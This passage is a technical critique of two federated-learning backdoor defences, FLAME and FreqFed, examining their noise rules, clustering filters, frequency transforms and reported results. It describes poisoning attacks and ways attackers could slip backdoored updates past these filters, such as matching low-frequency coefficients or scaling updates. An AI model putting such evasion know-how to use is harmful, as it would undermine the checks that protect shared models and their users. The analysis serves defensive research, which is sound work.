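Nguyen and colleagues also want a bound that the attacker can't influence, but the median only limits that influence. As long as most clients are honest, the median lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates, though the attacker can move it within that range. With 60 honest and 40 malicious clients, 40 very long updates put the median between the 50th and 51st shortest honest ones, while 40 very short updates put it between the 10th and 11th. The filter can't prevent this, since rejected models count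 towards the median. A higher S allows the remaining malicious updates to be longer, although it also increases the noise.

### How much noise FLAME adds

FLAME takes its noise rule from differential privacy, a way of limiting what the output of a computation can reveal about any single record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

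$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Small values of ε and δ mean that one record hardly affects the result. A standard way to achieve this is to add normally distributed noise in proportion to the sensitivity Δ, which is the greatest change that one record can cause:

$$\sigma = \Delta \cdot \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

FLAME replaces Δ by the clipping bound S and calls the rest λ:

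$$\sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues use ε = 3,705 for images, 395 for traffic and 4,191 for text. The resulting λ is 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for traffic. In the seven-client example, λ = 0.01 gives σ = 0.022.

The total noise is larger than σ suggests, because FLAME adds noise to every parameter. With p parameters, the noise vector has a length of about σ√p. For the traffic model, which has about 507,000 parameters, this is about seven times the clipping bound S. For CIFAR-10 it is 1.6 times S. But the noise points in a random direction, and its typical size along any fixed direction, including the backdoor's, is only σ, which is a hundredth or a thousandth of S. The noise therefore usually can't cancel the backdoor part of an update. It presumably works by disturbing all parameters at once, which harms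 weakly trained behaviour before it harms the main task.

### The two theorems behind the noise

FLAME claims in Theorem 1 that a differentially private global model is "backdoor-free" if the server adds noise according to this rule. It takes D to be the clean data and D′ the poisoned data, and argues that if training produces nearly the same distribution of models from both, poisoning has made hardly any difference and the model has no backdoor.

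This reading is sound when ε is small and covers all of the poisoned data. Let O be the set of models that contain the backdoor, and suppose clean training produces one with probability 0.001. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, poisoned training then produces one with probability at most about 0.0012. But when m records change, the exponent grows from ε to mε, and a malicious client can poison hundreds of records.

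With FLAME's values, the inequality guarantees practically nothing, even for one record. For ε = 395, the factor e^ε is about 10^171. A backdoor that clean training would produce with probability 10^−100 could appear every time after poisoning without violating the inequality. The usual proof of the noise formula also covers only ε below 1. Any protection FLAME's noise provides at these settings therefore does not follow from differential privacy.

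The derivation has another gap. Nguyen and colleagues start by adding noise to each local model separately and show, correctly, that this is equivalent to adding noise once to the average. The required variance is then

$$\sigma^2 = \lambda^2 \cdot \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^2$$

where Δᵢ is the sensitivity of client i's model. The server can't compute the Δᵢ without the clients' data, so they assume that sensitivity grows with the length of an update and replace everything after λ² by S².

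These two quantities differ greatly when there are many clients. Two clipped updates can differ by at most 2S, so no Δᵢ can exceed 2S after clipping, and the sum divided by n² is at most 4S²/n. For 100 clients this is 0.04 S², so FLAME's σ is at least five times what the derivation requires. The error is on the safe side, but it means the formula can't be an estimate of the smallest sufficient amount of noise, although the paper presents it as one.

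The extra noise makes FLAME more private than it would be at its nominal ε. If the server accepts 60 models, replacing one clipped update moves the average by at most 2S/60. With this bound, the noise formula gives an ε of about 13 for the traffic data, ignoring any effect of the replaced model on the filter and on S. An ε of 13 is far better than 395, but e^13 is still more than 400,000, and this is for a single malicious client in a single round.

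Theorem 2 is supposed to justify the filter and the clipping. It asserts that backdoored models with a large angle to the honest ones, or with large parameters, have high sensitivity, so that less noise is needed after their removal. Nguyen and colleagues prove it for linear models, whose output is

$$f(w; x) = w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$$

The FLAME paper argues that changing the length of the model's weight vector w, or the angle θ between w and an input, greatly changes the output. But the filter measures the angle between two models. The proof also deals with how the prediction changes, whereas sensitivity is defined by how a result changes with the training data.

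Even if the theorem holds, the defence needs something closer to its converse, namely that models with a small angle and ordinary length have weak backdoors. This can fail in a linear model. Suppose an honest model is w = (1, 0), a backdoored one is w′ = (1, 0.1), and the second coordinate of every ordinary input is 0. The two models are less than six degrees apart and agree on all ordinary inputs, but for the trigger (0, 50) the honest model outputs 0 and the backdoored one outputs 5. For neural networks, which are not linear, Nguyen and colleagues rely on measurements and acknowledge that a proof remains an open problem even when all the data is in one place.

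### How much noise each stage saves

The measurement that should confirm Theorem 2 uses the traffic data. In each round 100 clients take part, 40 of them malicious, and Nguyen and colleagues add noise of different strengths after no other defence, after filtering, and after filtering and clipping. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy and then main-task accuracy:

| σ | Noise only | After filtering | After filtering and clipping |
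|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone removes the backdoor only at σ = 0.10, and main-task accuracy then falls to 54.2%. After filtering, σ = 0.01 is enough. But 0.01 is the lowest noise level in the comparison, so filtering alone might have removed the backdoor. For the same reason, the experiment can't support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that clipping further reduces the noise needed. It does show that clipping preserves main-task accuracy at each noise level.

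### Results against attacks and other defences

The main comparison uses an attack called constrain-and-scale, which trains a backdoored model under a penalty for differing from honest ones and then adjusts the length of its update. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the competing defences themselves. Each cell again gives backdoor accuracy and then main-task accuracy, in percent:

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Traffic |
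|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| Auror | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
| Adaptive averaging | 100 / 22.4 | 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 87.4 |
| Clipping and noise only | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| Median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

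Krum uses only the model closest to its neighbours, so one wrong choice can put the backdoor into the global model. On CIFAR-10, the attack is more successful against several filters than against no defence, because these filters reject honest models and so raise the share of malicious ones among the rest. Taking the median of each parameter removes the backdoor on all three datasets, as FLAME does. However, FLAME has higher main-task accuracy than the median, by nearly 42 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3 points on Reddit.

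FLAME's results against other attacks on CIFAR-10 varied. When several clients each planted part of a backdoor, FLAME reduced backdoor accuracy from 93.8% to 3.2% and raised main-task accuracy from 57.4% to 76.2%. Against a backdoor for rare, unusual inputs, it reduced backdoor accuracy from 42.8% to 4.0%, but main-task accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 79.3%. Against projected gradient descent, which limits how far the malicious model can move during training, backdoor accuracy fell from 56.1% to 0.5% and main-task accuracy from 68.8% to 65.1%. These main-task losses of 5.0 and 3.7 points are larger than the phrase "negligible impact" in the paper's abstract suggests. Against an attack that only tried to ruin the model, FLAME raised main-task accuracy from 46.7% to 91.3%.

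A simpler combination of K-means clustering, a fixed clipping bound of 1 and noise with σ = 0.01 left backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 51.9%, compared with 0% for FLAME in the same setting. FLAME's noise slows honest training slightly. In a test on six types of device without attackers, FLAME needed an average of 1.67 more rounds, and at most four more, to reach 99% of the accuracy of undefended training.

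### What the filter's "true positive rate" means

Nguyen and colleagues also report how well the filter did, but their terms are misleading. They define the true positive rate (TPR) as

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

where TP is the number of malicious models that the filter rejects and FP the number of honest models that it rejects. This is usually called precision. It is the share of rejected models that are malicious, whereas a true positive rate is normally the share of malicious models that the filter rejects. Their true negative rate (TNR) is similarly the share of accepted models that are honest.

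| | "TPR" | "TNR" |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

On Reddit, the filter rejected every malicious model, but it also rejected seven honest models for every two malicious ones. The 22.2% figure is the share of rejected models that were malicious, not the detection rate. On the traffic data, about 40% of the rejected models were honest.

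The filter did worse on CIFAR-10. Only 23.8% of the models it rejected were malicious, and rejecting models at random would give about 20%, because a fifth of the clients are malicious. The two reported percentages would fit 42 rejected models, 10 of them malicious, and 58 accepted models, eight of them malicious. That makes 18 malicious clients in 100 rather than 20, so the figures may be averages. The accepted group still contained enough malicious models to matter, and Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise with removing the backdoor. FLAME's 0% on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that cosine distance found the attackers.

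They also apply the definitions inconsistently. They report a TNR of 100% for the round in which half of the clients were malicious and FLAME accepted everything. That matches the usual definition, but their own formula gives 50%.

### Filtering models that the server should not see

The server needs every client's model to compute pairwise distances. This conflicts with the purpose of federated learning, because a local model can reveal whether a particular record was in the client's training data, or what proportion of the data belongs to each class. Secure aggregation encrypts the models so that the server learns only their sum, but the server can't compute the pairwise angles FLAME needs from that sum.

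Nguyen and colleagues therefore offer a version for two servers. Each client splits every parameter into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each server. Neither server can recover the parameter from its own share, but together they can compute the distances, the clusters and the clipped average by secure two-party computation, a set of protocols for calculating with such shares. This version replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, an older and simpler clustering algorithm that needs a fixed neighbourhood distance, which is found by binary search. This avoids building the spanning tree, which takes a lot of computation under encryption. The approximation barely reduced accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it rejected all the malicious models, whereas the original filter had missed some.

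The computation took 22,082 seconds, about six hours, for one round with 100 clients and the Reddit model on two servers in a fast local network. At that speed, 100 rounds would take more than 25 days. The dot products alone require about 99 billion multiplications, since there are 4,950 pairs of clients and 20 million parameters. Nguyen and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because phones are often offline anyway.

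*FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same protection increases the time for 50 CIFAR-10 models from 2.6 to 766.1 seconds. Clustering accounts for only about 42 of those seconds, because its running time depends on the number of clients and not on the size of the models. In a bachelor's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, Yordanov (2025) also found that computing the pairwise cosines takes most of the time, while clipping and adding noise take little. Yordanov tried revealing some intermediate values to save time, but concluded that the time saved did not justify the loss of privacy.

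The two-server version protects privacy only if the servers follow the protocol and do not collude. Yordanov's implementation also covers servers that deviate from the protocol. Li and colleagues run FLAME on a programmable chip that keeps the models in a protected area and lets clients check which program it is running. The chip takes about 1.5 seconds to process the 50 CIFAR-10 models, less than the unprotected software, but clients have to trust the hardware, and the security model excludes physical attacks on it. This version computes the cosines from the updates rather than the whole models. Three of its five authors also worked on FLAME, which suggests that FLAME was meant to compare updates too.

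## How FreqFed compares low-frequency components

FLAME's filter compares two models on all their parameters. FreqFed rewrites each model as a sum of cosine waves and compares only the low-frequency waves, about an eighth of the total. Fereidooni and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls training can manipulate any measure that the server computes directly on the weights, and they expect frequencies to be harder to manipulate. The clustering that follows resembles FLAME's, so any advantage in detection must come from the transform, from dropping the higher frequencies, or from small differences in the clustering rule.

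### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes a list of numbers by how much of several fixed patterns it contains. For lists of four numbers there are four patterns, each sampled from a cosine wave:

| Frequency k | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65) |
| 2 | (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50) |
| 3 | (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27) |

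The coefficient for a pattern is the dot product of the list with that pattern. For (4, 3, 2, 1), the coefficients are 5, 2.23, 0 and 0.16. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results gives back (4, 3, 2, 1), so the transform loses no information.

The squares of the four numbers add up to 30, and so do the squares of the coefficients. Engineers call this sum the energy. Here 99.9% of it is in the two lowest frequencies, because the list falls steadily from left to right. Photographs also have most of their energy in the low frequencies, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) describes the higher frequencies of natural images as almost negligible. This concentration of energy makes the DCT useful for compressing images.

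The coefficients depend heavily on the order of the numbers. The list (4, 1, 3, 2) has the same entries, but its coefficients are 5, 0.77, 1 and 1.85. The first coefficient stays the same because it depends only on the average. About two thirds of the remaining energy is now in the highest frequency, which previously had almost none.

For a list x of length d, the general formula is

$$X(k) = \alpha_k \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} x_i \cos\left(\frac{\pi k (2i+1)}{2d}\right), \qquad \alpha_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}}, \quad \alpha_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{d}} \ \text{ for } k > 0$$

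The constants α give every pattern a length of one. A matrix needs two frequencies, one for each direction. As *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution* (2012) explains, one can simply apply the one-dimensional transform along each dimension in turn. For a matrix with M rows and N columns this gives

$$X(k,l) = \alpha_k \beta_l \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n) \cos\left(\frac{\pi k(2m+1)}{2M}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi l(2n+1)}{2N}\right)$$

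where α uses M in place of d, and β uses N. Take the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (2, 1). Its coefficients are 5 for the average, 1 for the difference between left and right, 2 for the difference between top and bottom, and 0 for the difference between the diagonals. The squares again add up to 30.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-dimensional transform to weight matrices with these constants. Fereidooni and colleagues instead print √(2/MN) when a frequency is zero and 1 otherwise, in both directions. The two versions agree for a 2 × 2 matrix but not for larger ones. For a 447 × 447 matrix, switching to the printed constants would divide the coefficient for the average by about 224, leave the rest of the first row and column unchanged, and multiply all other coefficients by about 224. The first row and column, which contain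 the lowest frequencies, would then have almost no effect on a cosine computed from the result. This is probably a misprint, but it would mislead anyone who programs FreqFed from the formula.

### From local models to accepted clients

FreqFed takes six steps in each round:

1. The server collects the local models.
2. It applies the two-dimensional DCT to each model and obtains a matrix of coefficients, V.
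3. It keeps the coefficients in row i and column j of V for which i + j ≤ ⌊|V|/2⌋, and writes them into a list F.
4. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of lists.
5. It runs HDBSCAN on these distances.
6. It averages the models in the largest cluster, giving each the same weight.

FreqFed discards the high frequencies only when it compares models. It averages the accepted models in full, so it does not remove anything that an accepted client has hidden in the high frequencies.

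In the third step, |V| must mean the side length of the square matrix V. If it meant the number of entries, the rule would keep every coefficient in almost any matrix. Rows and columns are numbered from zero, so the rule selects a triangle in the low-frequency corner of V. With h = ⌊|V|/2⌋, the triangle contains (h + 1)(h + 2)/2 coefficients. This gives 6 of 16 coefficients for a 4 × 4 matrix and 1,326 of 10,000 for a 100 × 100 matrix. The fraction approaches one eighth as the matrix grows.

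The algorithm assumes a square matrix V, but the FreqFed paper does not specify how to form V from a neural network's layers, which have different shapes. The weight matrices in the digit recogniser of McMahan and colleagues range from 784 × 200 to 200 × 10. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, have four-dimensional weight arrays.

One solution is to write all 199,210 parameters of the digit recogniser in a single list, add 599 zeros, and cut it into 447 rows of 447 numbers. If the first layer's weights are listed unit by unit, each row covers a little more than half of one unit's 784 weights. Vertical neighbours then belong either to different units or to pixels about 16 image rows apart, so a "smooth" column has no obvious meaning. Another solution is to transform each layer separately, which requires a rule for matrices that aren't square. *TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026), a defence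 for swarms of drones, avoids the problem by applying the one-dimensional transform to the whole list of parameters. Each choice retains a different part of the same model, so two implementations of FreqFed could reject different clients.

FreqFed lacks FLAME's clipping and noise, so a malicious model that gets past the clustering enters the average at full strength. It also lacks FLAME's majority rule, so the cluster that the server keeps can contain a minority of the models. Fereidooni and colleagues do not report their HDBSCAN settings.

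Later work has nonetheless interpreted FreqFed's design as including a majority rule. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) sets the minimum cluster size to at least half of the clients and cites both FLAME and FreqFed for its assumptions and settings.

The last step can also be implemented wrongly, because the hdbscan library gives the label −1 to all outliers, the models that belong to no cluster. Code that follows the pseudocode literally counts the models under each label and keeps those with the most frequent label. If most models were outliers, the server would keep the outliers and discard the rest.

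### Two reasons for keeping low frequencies

Fereidooni and colleagues give two reasons for comparing low frequencies: most of the energy in a network's weights lies there, and networks learn low frequencies before high ones.

The first reason is well supported for the small filters in image networks. A convolutional layer slides grids of weights, often 3 × 3, across an image. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) examined these grids in two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Their energy was spread evenly over all DCT components before training, but afterwards most of it was in the lowest components, which represent the average and simple gradients. Frequency has a clear meaning in a 3 × 3 grid because adjacent weights apply to adjacent pixels. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) also restricts its spectral analysis to individual grids, because their frequencies directly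 affect how the layer filters an image.

This doesn't carry over to a whole network. Weights from different grids belong to different channels, and the order of the channels is arbitrary. The models for Reddit posts and network traffic contain no image filters at all. Papers that compress weights with the DCT seem to recognise this:

- *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution* makes its case for using few frequencies conditional on the weight matrices being smooth.
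- *Tensor Reordering for CNN Compression* (2020) keeps the lowest frequencies across a layer's input channels, but reorders the channels first. Reordering could not help if the spectrum did not depend on the order.
- Dubovik and colleagues measure the energy in each row and column of coefficients and select the largest, wherever they are.
- *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space* (2021) even prefers high frequencies to low ones, a choice it defends with experiments.

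FreqFed needs low frequencies to contain a large part of the difference between honest and poisoned updates. Fereidooni and colleagues postulate this, but none of their tables or figures compares the spectra of the two. Showing that most of a model's energy is in low frequencies would not be enough. A local model is W = G + U, where G is the global model and U is the client's update. If U is small compared with G, nearly all of the energy in W comes from G, which is the same for every client in the round and therefore cannot help identify the malicious ones.

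The second reason uses "frequency" in a different sense. *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis* (2018) treats a network as a function and studies how quickly its output changes as its input changes. If the target is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, training usually captures the slow wave first. The paper derives this for networks with small weights. This result is about the shape of the function, whereas FreqFed measures frequencies across the weights in the order a computer stores them.

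The frequencies of a network's function are different from the frequencies of its weights, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has one input, four hidden units, and outgoing weights (4, 3, 2, 1). If the hidden units are reordered, along with their incoming weights, so that the outgoing weights become (4, 1, 3, 2), the network still gives the same output for every input, and the frequencies of its function do not change. But the DCT coefficients of the outgoing weights change from 5, 2.23, 0 and 0.16 to 5, 0.77, 1 and 1.85. So even if training changes the low frequencies of the function first, that is no reason to expect it to change the low-frequency coefficients of the weights first.

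Fereidooni and colleagues again mix the two meanings of "low frequency" when they discuss speaker recognition. They expect a trigger that the attacker adds to the low frequencies of the sound to show up in the low frequencies of the weights. The DCT of the weights contains no information about pitch, so there is no obvious connection between the two.

### What the transform does to the cosine

Before FreqFed drops any coefficients, the transform has no effect on the angles. Write the patterns as the rows of a matrix D, so that the coefficients of u are Du. All rows have length one and are at right angles to one another, which means that DᵀD is the identity matrix. For any two vectors,

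$$(Du)\cdot(Dv) = u^{T}D^{T}D\,v = u \cdot v$$

An orthonormal transform preserves dot products, and therefore lengths, angles and cosine distances. The same holds for the two-dimensional transform, because it applies one orthonormal transform after another. HDBSCAN would therefore form the same clusters from all the coefficients as from the parameters themselves. Huang and Yang conclude from this property that FreqFed "yields no significant improvement over FLAME". That conclusion does not follow from this property alone, because FreqFed discards most of the coefficients before clustering. Huang and Yang also did not test it, since their experiments did not include FLAME.

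The effect of discarding coefficients depends on the order of the parameters. Let u = (1, 1, 1, 1) be an honest update, and let the attacker send v = u + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2). The cosine between them is 4/(2 × 2.83) = 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. The frequency coefficients are (2, 0, 0, 0) for u and (2, 0, 2, 0) for v. If only the two lowest frequencies are kept, both become (2, 0), so their cosine is 1.00 and the comparison cannot distinguish the attack from the honest update.

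Suppose that the same network stores its weights in a different order, and the attacker's deviation reads (1, 1, −1, −1). The honest update is still (1, 1, 1, 1). The malicious one is (2, 2, 0, 0), with the coefficients 2, 1.85, 0 and −0.77:

| Order of the deviation | Cosine over all parameters | Cosine over the two lowest frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.93 |
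| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The attack is the same in every row. All clients in a round use the same order, so the server's comparison is consistent, but that order depends on how someone numbered the units before training. Whether the low frequencies reveal a particular deviation therefore depends partly on this arbitrary numbering. The same is true of the output layer, where the order depends on whether "bird" is class 2 or class 7.

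In a large network, most of these effects of ordering should average out. Shuffling a list at random gives every coefficient except the one for the average the same expected energy. In the example, the deviation's squared coefficient for k = 1 is 0, 0.59 or 3.41 depending on the order. The mean of these is 1.33, a third of the deviation's energy. An eighth of the coefficients of a long shuffled list will therefore contain about an eighth of the energy of each component: the shared signal, the private noise and the backdoor. The cosines depend only on the ratios between these energies, so they stay about the same. For the 2.7 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 network, FreqFed keeps about 338,000 coefficients. The typical size of the cosine between two unrelated directions then rises from around 0.0006 to around 0.0017, which makes the comparison slightly less precise.

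If the order of the parameters is close to random, FreqFed's detector is roughly FLAME's filter applied to an eighth of the measurements. In real networks the order isn't completely random, because the weights of one unit usually sit next to each other, image filters are smooth, and some layers have larger weights than others. These regularities could help or harm FreqFed. Suppose that, in the signal-and-noise model, honest training has an eighth of its energy in the low frequencies. If the weak backdoor (B = 0.01, with similar clients) has half of its energy there, the cosine between an honest client and a malicious one falls from 0.905 to 0.893, compared with 0.909 between honest clients, so detection becomes a little easier. But if a strong backdoor (B = 1) has only a hundredth of its energy there, that cosine rises from 0.66 to 0.88 and most of the evidence disappears.

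In the only direct measurement in this literature, Huang and Yang recorded which frequencies had the most energy in the gradients of 50 clean and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds. Older backdoor attacks spread their energy widely, but an attack that aligns its gradients with those of the main task differed from honest clients mostly in the middle frequencies, not the low ones that FreqFed compares. Huang and Yang attribute this to the attackers imitating honest clients at low frequencies. However, the measured spectrum, like FreqFed's, depends on the order of the parameters.

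It also doesn't help FreqFed if the backdoor changes only a few weights, because a single changed weight spreads over all frequencies. For example, the list (0, 0, 1, 0) has the coefficients 0.50, −0.27, −0.50 and 0.65. In a long list, roughly an eighth of the changed weight's energy ends up in the part that FreqFed keeps, and the change remains as diluted as before.

### Results on image backdoors

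FreqFed nevertheless did very well in the experiments that Fereidooni and colleagues ran. For CIFAR-10 they gave the attacker 30% of the clients, poisoned half of each malicious client's data, and used an iid rate of 0.9, which means nearly mixed data. The first three columns of figures give backdoor accuracy (BA) and the last three main-task accuracy (MA), in percent. "No defence" means an attack on an undefended server:

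| Backdoor | BA, no attack | BA, no defence | BA, FreqFed | MA, no attack | MA, no defence | MA, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 91.9 |
| Pixel pattern (3DFed) | 9.9 | 94.6 | 10.4 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Cars in front of stripes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| Rare images | 4.2 | 73.4 | 4.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| Several pixel patterns | 0.0 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 89.6 | 91.5 |
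| Pattern split among clients | 0.4 | 93.8 | 0.4 | 76.4 | 57.4 | 76.2 |

3DFed is an attack framework that adapts to the server's responses and sends decoy models. In every row, FreqFed brings backdoor accuracy to within half a point of its value without an attack, and main-task accuracy is at most 0.2 points lower. The filter alone must be responsible, so these results are better evidence for detection by angle than FLAME's.

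However, these conditions favour detection, because mixed data keeps honest updates close together and a poisoned data rate of 50% should make malicious updates point well away from them. But Fereidooni and colleagues also varied the shares of poisoned data and malicious clients and the mix of data, and they report that FreqFed remained effective as long as fewer than half of the clients were malicious. It also removed the backdoor in all 15 combinations of five graph networks and three molecule or protein datasets, with 49% of the clients malicious.

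The FreqFed paper reports backdoor and main-task accuracy but not how many models the filter rejected correctly. Fereidooni and colleagues' conference slides give true positive and true negative rates of 100% in every row, using the usual definition of the true positive rate, unlike the FLAME paper. Perfect scores are surprising for an algorithm that tends to mark some honest points as outliers. Several accuracies in the slides also differ from those in the paper, so the perfect rates may come from other runs. For the backdoor with rare images, main-task accuracy under FreqFed is 80.1% in the slides and 86.0% in the paper, although the figures without a defence are identical.

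### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows that the server compares low frequencies can try to imitate an honest model there. Fereidooni and colleagues tested this by training the malicious clients to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term is the error on the ordinary and the backdoor task. The second is the cosine distance between the low frequencies of the malicious model and those of an honest one. In one version the attacker knows the honest clients' models, and in the other it trains a substitute on its own clean data. The setting was α = 0.7, 25% malicious clients, 50% poisoned data and an iid rate of 0.7. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy and then main-task accuracy, in percent:

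| | Attack, no defence | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest models known | 95.4 / 94.9 | 0.0 / 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10, honest models known | 100.0 / 83.9 | 0.0 / 85.7 |
| MNIST, honest models unknown | 93.8 / 92.6 | 0.0 / 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, honest models unknown | 100.0 / 84.3 | 0.0 / 85.0 |

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. FreqFed stopped the attack each time, but the penalty may have been too weak to matter. It compares whole models, which contain the same global model G and so have tiny cosine distances. If two models differ by 3% of their length, the distance is about 0.0005, and multiplying it by 1 − α = 0.3 leaves about 0.0001. A classification error of even 0.1 would be hundreds of times larger. A determined attacker would reduce α to strengthen the penalty, but the table only includes results for α = 0.7.

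Fereidooni and colleagues partly answer this objection in an appendix, where they also test an attack that automatically adjusts the strength of its constraint, both with and without knowledge of the defence. They report a backdoor accuracy of 0% when 10% to 49% of clients are malicious and 10% to 100% of the data is poisoned. But they describe the experiment in a single paragraph without a table, and do not name the dataset.

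The FreqFed paper attributes the method's success to the difficulty of controlling the frequencies precisely during training. This isn't convincing, because each frequency coefficient is a weighted sum of parameters, which training can adjust as easily as the parameters themselves. The attacker can also compute the cosine similarity between low-frequency components as exactly as the server does.

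In another test, the attacker tried to confine the backdoor to high frequencies. After each epoch, it replaced the low-frequency coefficients of its model with those of a clean model, converted the result back into weights, and continued training. The attacker had 30% of the clients and poisoned half of their data. The paper lists a backdoor accuracy of 0.0% in every case, and these main-task accuracies, in percent:

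| | No attack | Attack, no defence | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8 | 83.9 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.1 |

Fereidooni and colleagues count this as a success for FreqFed, but the attack had already failed without any defence, with backdoor accuracy of about zero. A footnote explains that the MNIST values are not exactly zero because the model misclassifies a few triggered images anyway. FreqFed seems to have rejected something harmful on MNIST, since main-task accuracy recovered from 83.9% to 96.6%, but there is no sign that it helped on CIFAR-10.

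FreqFed concludes that a backdoor cannot work without changing the low frequencies, based on an experiment that overwrites an eighth of a network's coefficients after every epoch. A simpler explanation for the result is that this overwriting disrupts whatever the network has just learned. The CIFAR-10 model has more than two million other coefficients, and the experiment does not rule out that a more careful attacker could use them.

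They also argue that the attacker could not have matched the low frequencies exactly, because the inverse transform relies on approximations. But with the correct constants, the inverse of D is Dᵀ, as Dubovik and colleagues note. The only inaccuracy is rounding, which is around one part in ten million in 32-bit arithmetic. Further training after the replacement would change the low frequencies far more than rounding would.

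Another test used triggers made of particular frequencies in the images. FreqFed reduced backdoor accuracy from 91.0–98.3% to 0%, whether the attacker poisoned 10% or all of its data. This is a good result against ordinary data poisoning, but the attack did not target FreqFed's filter, which examines frequencies in the weights rather than in the images.

### Comparison with FLAME and other defences

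Fereidooni and colleagues compared FreqFed with nine other defences against the constrain-and-scale attack, with 25% malicious clients. The table gives backdoor accuracy (BA) on the three datasets and then main-task accuracy (MA), in percent:

| Defence | BA, Reddit | BA, CIFAR-10 | BA, traffic | MA, Reddit | MA, CIFAR-10 | MA, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.6 | 56.0 | 85.4 |
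| Krum | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 91.0 |
| Adaptive averaging | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 22.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Median | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 22.1 | 45.1 | 89.6 |
| Clipping and noise only | 17.8 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 14.7 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| Auror | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 30.1 | 71.9 |
| BayBFed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 86.3 | 95.3 |
| FoolsGold | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 77.6 | 95.7 |
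| DeepSight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| FLAME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 85.6 | 96.1 |
| FreqFed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 86.5 | 96.5 |

BayBFed computes a probability measure over each client's weights, and DeepSight examines the models' internals for signs of the data that produced them. In the paper's table, FoolsGold, DeepSight and FLAME all reduce backdoor accuracy to zero on all three datasets, as FreqFed does, which contradicts the text's description of FreqFed as the only defence effective on all three. FreqFed's advantage over FLAME is in main-task accuracy, by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points. The slides omit FLAME, DeepSight and BayBFed from the comparison, which makes FreqFed's lead look much larger.

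The results also conflict with those in the FLAME paper, although Rieger, Fereidooni and Sadeghi co-wrote both. Nguyen and colleagues measured a backdoor accuracy of 100% for FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 and on traffic data, compared with 0% in the FreqFed paper. The median stopped the attack on traffic data in the FLAME paper but not in the FreqFed paper. These reversals suggest that small changes in the set-up can decide whether a defence seems to work, so differences of less than one point between FreqFed and FLAME are little evidence that either defence is better.

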